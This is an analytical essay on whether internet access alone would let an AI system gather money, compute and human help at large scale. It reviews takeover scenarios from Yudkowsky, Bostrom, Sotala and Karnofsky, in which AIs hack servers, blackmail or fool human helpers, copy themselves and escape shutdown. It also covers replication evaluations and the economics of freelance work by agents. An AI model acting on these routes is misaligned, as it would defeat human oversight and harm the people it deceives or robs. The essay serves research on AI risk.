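# Is Internet Access Enough for an AI System to Acquire Resources on a Large Scale?

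## The claim and where it came from

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking one action after another and reacting to the results. Developers now usually build agents around a language model, and most such agents act on the world only through a network connection. Such an agent, with no body or machinery of its own, is a *digital-only agent*. It can write messages and software, move files and place orders, but these actions have physical effects only if a person or another machine responds.

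For about two decades, writers on AI risk have argued versions of the *sufficiency claim*, that internet access alone gives a capable enough AI system what it needs to acquire resources on a large scale. The resources are money, computing power and human help, and "large scale" means roughly the scale of large organisations. Sceptics reply that physical production, legal identity and organised resistance would keep such a system weak, however clever it was.

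Much depends on what "capable enough" means. A defender of the claim can always answer objections by assuming a more capable system, and the claim is true by definition if ability is measured by how much a system gets done online. The useful version specifies the ability in advance, without referring to the resources. For example, would an internet connection be enough for a system that writes software as well as a paid engineer, and can work for a day without help, to acquire resources on a large scale?

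### Affordances and sponsors

An *affordance* is something a system can do in its surroundings, such as send an email, make a payment or rent a server. Affordances depend on more than skill. Two copies of the same model have the same skills, but if only one has the login to a bank account, only that one can pay a bill. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) makes a similar distinction between a "central system", which has some degree of intelligence, and the "peripheral systems" through which it alters the world. A mind with no peripheral systems is like a patient with locked-in syndrome, awake but unable to move or speak. The paper counts words as a peripheral system because they can affect the physical world. It also notes that even a superintelligence starts with only the peripheral systems that already exist. For a digital-only agent, these are the internet's shops, banks,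 server farms and inboxes, and the people behind them.

That list is long, so the objection that an AI "has no body" is weak by itself. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers that a simple laptop with an internet connection can produce dangerous outcomes.

Agents in commercial use normally also have a *sponsor*, the person or company that supplies an agent's accounts, money, computing power and legal standing. A sponsored agent's success at running a profitable shop does not show that it could have opened the shop's bank account. The word "alone" in the sufficiency claim excludes sponsors, but much of the evidence people cite involves sponsored agents.

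### Why the argument needs a premise about means

The claim that internet access is enough to acquire resources often appears alongside the claim that resources would be useful to an AI system. The *instrumental convergence thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that certain subgoals, including acquiring resources, help with a wide variety of final goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove theorems. Money would let it hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs.

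Philosophers dispute whether an AI would seek money just because money is useful for its goals. Ben Goertzel, whose objection Bales and colleagues discuss, points out that the goals that matter are the ones future systems will actually have, which may not be typical of goals in general. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

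A system could also be able to acquire wealth but have no motive to do so. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) calls overlooking this possibility the giant cheesecake fallacy. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it does not follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. A person could supply the motive, however, by telling an agent to make as much money as it can.

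People notice less often that motive depends on means. An agent that reasons about how to reach its goal compares the actions open to it. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to gather resources succeeds, *G* what success would add to the agent's goal, and *L* what failure would cost it (its operators may switch it off, for instance). The attempt is worth making only if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, if *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

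If the loss from failure is nine times the gain from success, the agent needs a better than 90% chance of success to justify trying. The usefulness of money affects the gain, *G*, but not the probability of success, *p*, which is what the sufficiency claim is about. A prisoner in solitary confinement would find a million dollars useful but spends no time trying to earn it. So an argument from "power is useful" to "the AI will pursue power" also needs a premise about the AI's means of getting power.

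Careful reconstructions of the argument state that premise separately. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of his later book, lists it as "Superpower", the premise that the system has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on earth under its control. Bales and colleagues also treat how an AI might get power as a separate question, and they identify three ways. The system might be far more capable than people at the relevant tasks (supercapability), AIs might become very numerous because copying them is cheap (supernumerosity), or humans might hand over power voluntarily, as when a military gives an AI control of its drones. Voluntary handover, however likely, doesn't support the claim that internet access is enough, because the AI then gets its power from a human sponsor.

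### The main versions

The best-known version comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. He imagines a civilisation locked in a box that can affect the outside world only through extremely slow manipulators. Its members would focus their creativity on finding the quickest way to get faster ones. His AI does this by email. It works out a design, orders laboratory materials from firms that make them on request, and finds someone on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into combining them. This produces a primitive microscopic machine, which builds better machinery until the AI has an industrial base that doesn't depend on people. Yudkowsky guessed that the process would take about a week. He also said that he was making the path up, and that a mind with more time to think would find a better one.

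This scenario assumes immense ability. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the AI thinks a million times faster than a person, so it does a year of thinking in 31 seconds and about 19,500 years of thinking in a week. It must also get an unprecedented piece of engineering right largely by thinking. Critics mainly object that the design would depend on measurements nobody has yet taken, and that collecting them would take years of research. Yudkowsky maintained his position, and in *AGI Ruin* (2022) he restated it as a general principle, that a system with high enough cognitive powers and any medium-bandwidth channel to the world will not have difficulty making itself independent of human infrastructure. He presented the laboratory order as a lower bound on what such a system could do.

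The scenario requires very little from the internet, only an order, a payment and a helper. The AI never builds a fortune or a workforce, because it bypasses the human economy. The scenario could therefore be sound without settling whether any system could grow rich online, and evidence about bank accounts or cloud bills has little bearing on it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who write as targets of such warnings, complain in *unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offers vague theoretical arguments and parables where a reader would expect evidence. This complaint seems fair when applied to the laboratory scenario, because no test of an existing system could refute a claim about a mind a million times faster than ours. The claim could still be true, even if it is untestable for now.

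Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) replaced the single story with a list of six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, lists them: intelligence amplification (the AI improves itself), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Several of these are ways of acquiring resources through a network. Hacking brings in stolen hardware and money, social manipulation brings in supporters, and economic productivity brings in earnings. But Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so an AI with the hacking superpower outmatches all the world's defenders by definition. If an AI had such a superpower, it would take little further argument to show that internet access is enough. It is harder to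 show that any system would ever reach that level.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the summary quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the relation between a supercomputer and a human to that between a human and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the relation between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but do not run the world. A member of the reading group objected that if one trading program began to take over the world's wealth, people would close the electronic markets and require shareholders to sign for their shares in person.

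Other critics objected that such scenarios depend on too many steps all succeeding. Kaj Sotala had suggested in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (2010) that an AI might buy large amounts of hardware or take it illegally. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) he replied to the critics that an AI could succeed by any one of many separate routes, so defenders have to block them all. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) applied the same reasoning to ability, arguing that an AI need not be superintelligent in every area if it has the "crucial capabilities" for the task, such as social manipulation or cyberwarfare. How skilled it must be at these depends on the strength of the world's defences.

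Suppose an AI has five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If every route also requires the AI to hold money under its own control, and it has a 20% chance of managing that, the total drops to about 8%, and adding more such routes cannot raise it above 20%. Sotala's argument is therefore weaker when the routes share a difficult step than when they are independent.

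Several of his routes involve no escape, because the AI's makers might release it themselves or put it in charge of a corporation. They might do so under pressure from competitors, because they trust it, or out of desperation. In one variant the AI officially only gives advice, but its advice has never been wrong and nobody will risk their job by going against it. These may well be the most likely routes, and in all of them the AI starts with a sponsor. Sotala also noted that an AI that expects a rival to act first may act even if its own chance of success is small. In terms of the inequality above, it has little left to lose, so a small *p* is enough.

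Another version of the claim concerns AI of only human ability. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) says that a human-level AI with direct internet access could hack millions of computers, run copies of itself on them and then perhaps earn a billion dollars. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave this version its fullest defence in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He sets aside the question of motive and assumes a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Such a system would be powerful because of its numbers, since he estimates that the computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies. To show how something without a body could be dangerous, he asks readers to imagine a population of highly skilled humans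 on another planet, as large as the earth's and growing fast, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Karnofsky argues that this ought to worry people, and that an equally large population of disembodied AIs should too.

The comparison answers the objection about bodies, but it is weaker on where the population comes from. People on another planet own their planet, with farms and power stations that nobody on earth can reach. A digital-only agent runs on servers that somebody owns and pays to power, and Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies start out on their developer's machines. He acknowledges that humans could unplug the servers and that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population to find some way round it, for example by recruiting human allies to rent property and servers. He calls the appendix that explains this "necessarily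 speculative". Without the developer's machines, a few copies would have to earn money and multiply to reach the population that his argument starts with.

A claim about human-level agents needs quite different evidence from a claim about superintelligence. Nobody can observe a superintelligence, so that dispute depends on physics, how far thought can replace experiment, and whether Davis was right about intelligence and power. Researchers can compare human-level agents with remote workers, small online firms, criminal gangs and the agents that companies already run. They can find out what these groups earn, what they pay for servers and how often they get caught. Billions of people already have human-level ability and an internet connection, and very few of them command the resources of a large organisation. If an AI did better, it would be because of something people lack, such as cheap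 copying or speed, and researchers can measure both.

### From thought experiment to test

In 2023 the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose team later became the independent evaluator METR, broke the idea into parts that one could test. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), defined a cluster of abilities that they called "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of this by itself:

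- make money, whether by freelance work or by cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice that a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The claim centers on *autonomous replication*, in which an AI system obtains computers and runs working copies of itself on them without human help. The evaluators deliberately left out escape from the developer because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody leaked or stole the weights. In that case, the system would have nothing to escape from.

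The evaluators tested four agents, three built on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, on twelve tasks that they judged easier than ARA itself. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though the evaluators warned that their tests could not rule out ARA in the near future. The scores are now out of date, but the set-up is still relevant. The agents often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers, so for most tasks the evaluators acted as sponsor and gave them working credentials: a cloud account, a telephone-service account, and in one case an email account and a debit card. Passing such a task would have been evidence of skill, but little evidence that internet access alone is enough.

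ARA also has no size. A system that earned just enough to rent one server, moved onto it and kept going would meet the definition and stay poor. The sufficiency claim asks for growth, and for a system without a sponsor growth depends on a chain of links:

1. The agent earns more than it costs to run.
2. It holds the money and can spend it, although banks and exchanges ask their customers for proof of identity.
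3. Money buys computing power on which more copies can run.
4. Theft of money or computers makes up for what the agent cannot earn or buy, for as long as its pursuers fail to catch up.
5. Hired or persuaded people do what the agent cannot do for itself.
6. The whole operation keeps growing in a world where chips come from factories and where governments and companies can fight back.

Earning, holding and buying form a loop. Suppose each dollar the agent spends on computing brings in *r* dollars, the agent manages to keep and spend a share *h* of that, and a share *s* of the copies it pays for survives to the next round. The size of the operation is then multiplied by *r* × *h* × *s* each round. If *r* is 1.5 and *h* and *s* are both 0.8, the factor is 0.96, so the operation shrinks even though the agent earns 50% more than it spends. Theft adds income from outside the loop but probably lowers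 *s*, while human allies might raise *h* by lending their names and *s* by lending their premises. If the factor does rise above 1, how long it can stay there depends on factories, electricity and the law.

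## Deciding how much counts as large-scale

People who argue about whether internet access is enough often have different amounts of resources in mind. A system that rents one server and pays the bill meets Kinniment and colleagues' definition of autonomous replication, whereas Karnofsky has in mind a population of AIs that could defeat every army on earth. Someone can consistently think the first is likely within a couple of years and the second is far-fetched, so evidence that a system can pay for a server will not persuade them of the larger claim.

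The possible targets can be compared in dollars a year and in computing power. Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the output of one H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives estimates that imply a rough price. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so it spent something like $17 billion in 2025. Over that year its capacity rose from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That works out to an average of around $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, or $17,500 a year, though a small customer would probably pay more.

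### From one server to a state

At the lowest level, an agent pays its own running costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of about a dollar an hour for an agent built on a cheap model from the Chinese company MiniMax, or about $8,760 a year if it runs day and night. Stronger models cost more. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, put the price of having GPT-5 do an hour's worth of human work at between $1 and $10.

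Running a thousand copies of the dollar-an-hour agent would cost about $9 million a year. At $2 an hour for an H100, the copies could use at most about 500 H100-equivalents in total.

The scale of a mid-sized firm or a large criminal group has no natural cut-off, but $100 million to $1 billion a year is a reasonable convention. An organisation that spent all of it on computing could rent about 6,000 to 57,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was about this size in 2023, when it spent $433 million on computing, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The claim that internet access is enough applies from this scale up, because a self-supporting agent, or even a thousand copies of one, is still far smaller than a large organisation.

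A leading AI company is now far bigger. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a filing in which Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and a "run rate" of $81 billion, the total if recent sales continued for a year. By You's figures, its spending on computing had reached nearly $10 billion a quarter. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using 1.7 million, which drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes.

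The highest level is a state. A round figure for its budget is $1 trillion a year, which is less than the British or French government spends. For computing power, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?*, a much less careful source, says that the United States hosts roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. Out of 20 million H100-equivalents, that would be 15 million and 3 million.

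| Scale | Dollars a year | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's running costs | about $9,000 | less than 1 |
| A thousand copies | about $9 million | up to 500 |
| Mid-sized firm or large criminal group | $100 million to $1 billion | 6,000 to 57,000 |
| Leading AI company | $81 billion in revenue, $40 billion in computing costs | 1.2 to 1.7 million (end of 2025) |
| State | $1 trillion or more | 3 million (China) to 15 million (United States) |

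A large state has much more money than any company, but on these figures Google owns more AI computing power than all of China hosts. A state also has powers that don't come from chips, such as taxing people, making laws and sending soldiers.

### Independence and danger are separate scales

Qu and colleagues sort agents in another way, by how far they have got free of a sponsor. They call an agent that needs no sponsor at all a *self-sovereign agent*, and they describe four levels on the way there:

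- Level 1, tool-assisted: the agent depends on a sponsor, who can end it by switching off the process or cancelling its credentials.
- Level 2, economically self-sustained: the agent controls its own funds and expects to cover its costs, but it still lives on one host or account, and whoever closes that stops it, however much money it has.
- Level 3, replication-persistent: the agent can start copies elsewhere, hand them its keys and memory, and do this faster than others take copies down.
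- Level 4, fully self-sovereign: the agent also revises its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change, so it can carry on after its developer has walked away.

None of these levels requires an agent to earn more than its own running costs. A fully self-sovereign agent might be a dozen copies barely covering their costs on $100,000 a year, while the millions of copies that a leading AI company runs for its customers are only tool-assisted. So when Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a "near-term possibility", they are making a claim about the lower end of the scale, and it could come true without any agent growing rich. They answer the objection that such agents would be insignificant by pointing to botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects. The comparison is fair, but it concerns influence and harm, and an agent can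 do a lot of harm without much money.

Sotala borrows Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other assets large enough for "complete world domination". No present state has that, so it belongs above the top of the ladder. A *major strategic advantage* is enough to threaten human society with catastrophe, which he takes to mean ten million or more deaths. This is hard to place on the ladder because an agent with the budget of a mid-sized firm might have it while a company with $81 billion in revenue does not. Sotala observes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence, and he suggests that skill in biological or cyber warfare might also be enough. It would be a mistake, then, to call a system harmless because it could never afford to take over the world, or to treat the danger it poses as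 evidence that it can get rich.

The size of the target also affects whether an agent would try. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* traces many classic arguments for AI risk to the assumption that taking over the world would be easy. Without that assumption, an AI faces real trade-offs. Sotala also considers AIs with smaller aims, such as one that breaks with its developers and might want only room to act and some protection against rival AIs. In the earlier inequality, a modest target lowers the gain, *G*, but raises the chance of success, *p*, and could be the better choice.

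### How long the climb takes

Suppose an agent starts with $10,000, a little more than a year's running costs at a dollar an hour. The number of doublings it needs to reach a target is

log₂(target ÷ starting sum).

Growing from $10,000 to $1 billion takes log₂(100,000), or about 17, doublings. Reaching $1 trillion takes log₂(100,000,000), or about 27. These counts apply to both savings and yearly budgets, as long as the starting and final sums are the same kind. Going from $1 billion to Anthropic's $81 billion takes only six or seven more doublings.

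The time required depends almost entirely on the growth rate:

| Growth rate | Doubling time | $10,000 to $1 billion | $10,000 to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% a month | 1 month | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 10% a week | 7 weeks | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 45% a quarter | 5.6 months | 7.7 years | 12.4 years |
| 3.3-fold a year | 7 months | 9.6 years | 15.4 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 17 years | 27 years |
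| 10% a year | 7.3 years | 121 years | 193 years |

The starting sum matters little by comparison. An agent that began with $100,000 would skip a little over three doublings. Stories of rapid enrichment can seem so plausible because a return of 10% a week sounds modest for a clever program with a few thousand dollars, yet that assumption alone is enough to turn the money into a billion dollars in under two and a half years.

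They do have to assume that the growth rate holds, and there are good reasons to doubt it. In its first week at 10%, the agent has to find $1,000 of profit. Once it has $1 billion, it has to find $100 million in a week, which is a different kind of problem. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent can support itself in a narrow line of work, or by being profitable only now and then. But a narrow line of work has few customers, and once the agent has served them all, its extra copies compete with each other and drive down the price. An early forum critic made the same point about high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. The critic guessed that a program that captured that entire market would make a billion or two dollars a year.

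The supply of computing power would also run short. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. An agent that grows faster than this must take a rising share of the stock. If it began with one H100-equivalent out of 20 million and doubled its holdings every month, it would have a tenth of the world's AI computing power after about two years, and all of it four months later. Its growth would have to slow before then. Even the industry's growth has slowed. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023.

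A newcomer has some room to acquire computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a fifth of the total. But that room may be shrinking. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for the output of AI models seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A shortage raises what an agent can charge for its services as well as what it pays for servers, but other buyers may be able to pay more. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, a podcast episode published by Patel (2026), argues that these two companies make more money from each unit of computing power than anyone else and can therefore outbid everyone else for it.

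Anthropic's accounts are a useful check because they show what happens to a very successful seller of AI labour as it grows. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about $2.07 in revenue for each dollar of computing. If computing were its only cost, and customers bought whatever it produced, the company could have doubled in size every quarter. Its revenue rose 45% in the next quarter, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as poor growth by the company's standards. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a surge in the following month, but also that Anthropic warned investors in the same filing that growth may slow sharply.

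These figures also give some support to the case for fast growth. A rise of 45% in three months is extraordinary for a company with billions in sales, and Anthropic's yearly spending on computing has gone up about ninety-fold since 2023. Size alone evidently doesn't stop exponential growth at these scales. But Anthropic grew by raising money, $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count, rather than by reinvesting its earnings, and it still has $131 billion on hand. It has also promised to pay $900.9 billion over the coming decades, nearly all of it for computing and the supporting infrastructure. That total is 27 times its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Suppliers sign such contracts with a company they can sue. An agent without a sponsor would have to grow using what it earned or stole, or find somebody willing to lend to it.

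### Three hundred million copies, on whose computers?

Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay appears to skip the stage in which an AI gradually builds up resources. He assumes that a developer builds a human-level AI around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or some 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and over a thousand times the staff of Google.

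Both inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky says that a later date would only make the population larger. But he assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and with her figure the same training run would yield about 30 million copies. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the date and the numbers "somewhat dramatic" but considers the focus on human-level AI sensible because that case's computing needs are the best worked out.

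Today's hardware gives smaller numbers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 480,000 H100s to run its models in late 2025, which allowed about 10²⁵ operations a day. If each copy needs as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, that is enough to run 1.2 million copies. Epoch AI itself compared the amount of text the models produced with the speed of human thought, and with the amount of text GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length. This gave 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, and only for tasks that the models could already do. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), which worked partly from the revenue of AI companies, gives 6.8 million for the entire world. Estimates that differ this much can indicate only the order of magnitude at best.

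Running 300 million copies at Karnofsky's rate, on hardware used as efficiently as OpenAI's, would take about 125 million H100-equivalents. That is six times the present world stock, which would reach that size in about a year and a half at its current growth rate. In October 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the machines then under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. The assumed number of copies is therefore no longer the weak part of the argument.

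The estimate is still weak support for the claim that internet access is enough, because the copies start out on their developer's machines. That makes the developer their sponsor, and the estimate describes what a leading AI company could do. It would bear on a digital-only agent only if the copies could seize and keep that hardware, or if an agent elsewhere could acquire as much hardware for itself.

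Karnofsky's appendix does include a case of the second kind. If people built human-level AI but kept it to a small share of the world's computers, he argues, a single AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies, recruit some human allies, earn money and rent more servers. He describes this world with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Growth is fast there because plenty of computing power is available and hardly anyone else is using it to run AIs. But people did not hold back in that way. By 2026 companies were buying computing power for AI as fast as factories could supply it, and an agent starting out alone had to compete for customers with millions of sponsored copies, some of them better models than itself.

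### Two objections from the forums

An early forum critic of takeover stories defined taking over the world as controlling a quarter of its output, which seemed cautious. The critic put world output at $85 trillion a year, so a quarter is about $21 trillion, some 260 times Anthropic's current run rate. They called the largest private fortune of the time a rounding error by comparison, but even that understates the gap, because it compares everything a person owns with only one year of output. At a 5% return, a fortune would have to be about $425 trillion to yield $21 trillion a year.

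That rules out an AI trading its way to world domination, but it is a weaker objection to Karnofsky, whose argument relies on the number of AIs. If 300 million copies each earned $71,000 a year, they would bring in the whole $21 trillion, though they would earn less in practice because so many new workers would push wages down. A thousand copies on the same pay would bring in $71 million, less than even a mid-sized firm. The critic and Karnofsky disagree more about how many AIs there would be than about what they could earn, and the number again depends on who supplies the computers. A quarter of world output is also a very high threshold, since an agent with a thousandth of that would still command as much as a large corporation.

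Another participant in those early discussions objected that an agent needs resources to acquire resources. If it cannot take over the internet with the computers it starts with, it never gets the additional computers that were supposed to make it strong enough. Someone replied that a few hundred machines might be enough to begin with, and that earning money would work as well as hacking.

Taken literally, the objection proves too much, because every large company started small. But it does identify a real threshold. Let *K* be the agent's capital, *g* the return it makes on that capital each week, and *c* its weekly running costs. Its capital grows only if

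*gK* > *c*, that is, if *K* > *c* / *g*.

At a dollar an hour, *c* is $168. An agent that makes 10% a week needs more than $1,680 to grow, so $10,000 is enough. If it makes 1% a week, which would still be an excellent return for a human investor, it needs more than $16,800. Starting with $10,000, it would lose money from the first week and go bankrupt in less than two years. A cheaper model lowers the threshold, and a richer sponsor or a single successful theft could put an agent above it.

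An agent that sells its labour is in a better position than one that invests, because it needs only enough money to keep running until its first customer pays. It also needs a computer from the start, which it cannot have bought itself. That computer comes from a developer, a customer, someone who has stolen the model's weights, or the unwitting owner of a hacked server. After that, the agent's success depends mainly on whether it earns more than it spends.

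## Checking whether an agent can earn more than it costs

An agent without a sponsor has to pay its own bills. Qu and colleagues state this as a *break-even condition*, which an agent meets when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

- E[R] is expected revenue, averaged over good and bad luck.
- C_inf is the cost of inference, which means running the model. An agent that rents a model pays for each *token*, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. An agent with its own copy of the weights pays for chips instead.
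- C_tool is what it pays for outside services, such as an image generator or another company's model.
- C_cloud is the rent for the server it works on and for storage.
- C_tx is the cost of moving money. Qu and colleagues have cryptocurrency fees in mind.
- C_retry is the money wasted on attempts that fail.

The length of the period matters because an agent that would be profitable over a year can still run out of money in its first week. Qu and colleagues therefore assume that the agent keeps reserves. Their formula has no term for finding customers. Advertising could go under tools, but in most real tests so far, agents have found it harder to get customers than to make something to sell.

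Inference costs vary a lot. Qu and colleagues cite a dollar an hour for a cheap model, so an agent using it continuously would cost $24 a day. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) measured what stronger models cost on real programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 58 of 63 tasks for a total of $75, or $1.19 per attempt. A typical attempt took 5.4 minutes, so running the model continuously would cost about $13 an hour, or $114,000 a year.

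Qu and colleagues mention a developer, Benavides, who reported that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If inference was its only expense and cost $1 an hour, or $168 a week, the agent would have made a profit of about $32. At $13 an hour, it would have lost almost $2,000. The difficulty for most agents is that models cheap enough to be profitable at ten cents a post can't do well-paid work.

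### The Remote Labor Index

The most direct evidence on well-paid work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240, with a total price of $143,991. The projects include floor plans, 3D product models, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $632.60.

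The agent gets the client's brief and files and hands in finished work. Three people independently compare this work with what the professional delivered. Each gives it a 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, a 2 if it is as good as the professional's work, and a 3 if it is better. The majority decides, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time.

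In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. By July 2026 the best rate was about 16%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that the testers could evaluate before the US government restricted access to the model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now reports 15.8%, or 38 of the 240. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, has no scores for newer models such as Fable 5.1, so the best agents today can probably do more.

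The failures have also become harder to spot. In 2025 the judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or empty files in 17.6%. One agent submitted eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In 2026, by contrast, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

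An agent working alone has to notice such problems in its own work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace human judges, and it passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people had passed 8.3%. Even if the AI judge passed every good project, fewer than half of those it passed were good. An agent that relied on this judge would send its clients more bad work than good.

### A worked example

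Suppose that a client pays *V* for acceptable work and nothing otherwise, that the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and that each attempt costs *c*. The agent breaks even if

*pV* ≥ *c*, that is, if *c* / *p* ≤ *V*.

The quantity *c* / *p* is the cost per accepted project, and it includes the money spent on failures. The testers capped what each agent could spend on a project, which puts an upper limit on *c*:

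| Agent | Spending cap | Automation rate | Cost per accepted project, at the cap | Expected revenue per attempt, at the average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | $30 | 2.5% | $1,200 | $16 |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | $800 | $40 |
| Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | $600 | $53 |
| Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $949 | $100 |

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the best automation rate rose about six-fold, but the spending cap rose five-fold, so the maximum cost per accepted project fell only from $1,200 to $949. Opus 4.8 is the only agent here that breaks even when it spends up to its cap, even though its success rate is half of Fable 5's.

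Agents do not always spend up to the cap. If a Fable 5 agent spends $75 per contract on inference, $5 on tools, $5 on a server and $3 on payment fees, its total cost is $88. These figures are guesses, but plausible ones. Expected revenue is $100, so the agent makes $12 per contract on average. C_retry is not counted separately because the agent spends the $88 on every contract, including the 84% that bring in nothing. In the growth loop described earlier, *r*, the return on each dollar spent, would be about 1.14. If the agent spent the full $150 on inference, it would lose $63 per contract on average.

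The result also depends on the project's price. At the median price of $200, expected revenue is only $32. The projects that agents completed in 2025 were relatively cheap (Manus's six were worth a total of $1,720, or $287 each on average), and at that average price Fable 5 would bring in $45 per attempt. This pattern may not hold for the newer models, since the Center for AI Safety found that their success rate does not fall as projects get longer.

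All of this assumes that the agent already has a contract. Mazeika and colleagues' "dollars earned" is the price that professionals charged for the projects an agent completed, and nobody paid the agents. A real freelancer has to find the client first. If a bid costs 50 cents to write and one in fifty succeeds, each contract costs another $25, and the $12 profit becomes a $13 loss. The agent must then collect its money, possibly from a client who disputes the work. It would also fail five out of six clients, and a freelancer with that record would soon struggle to find new ones.

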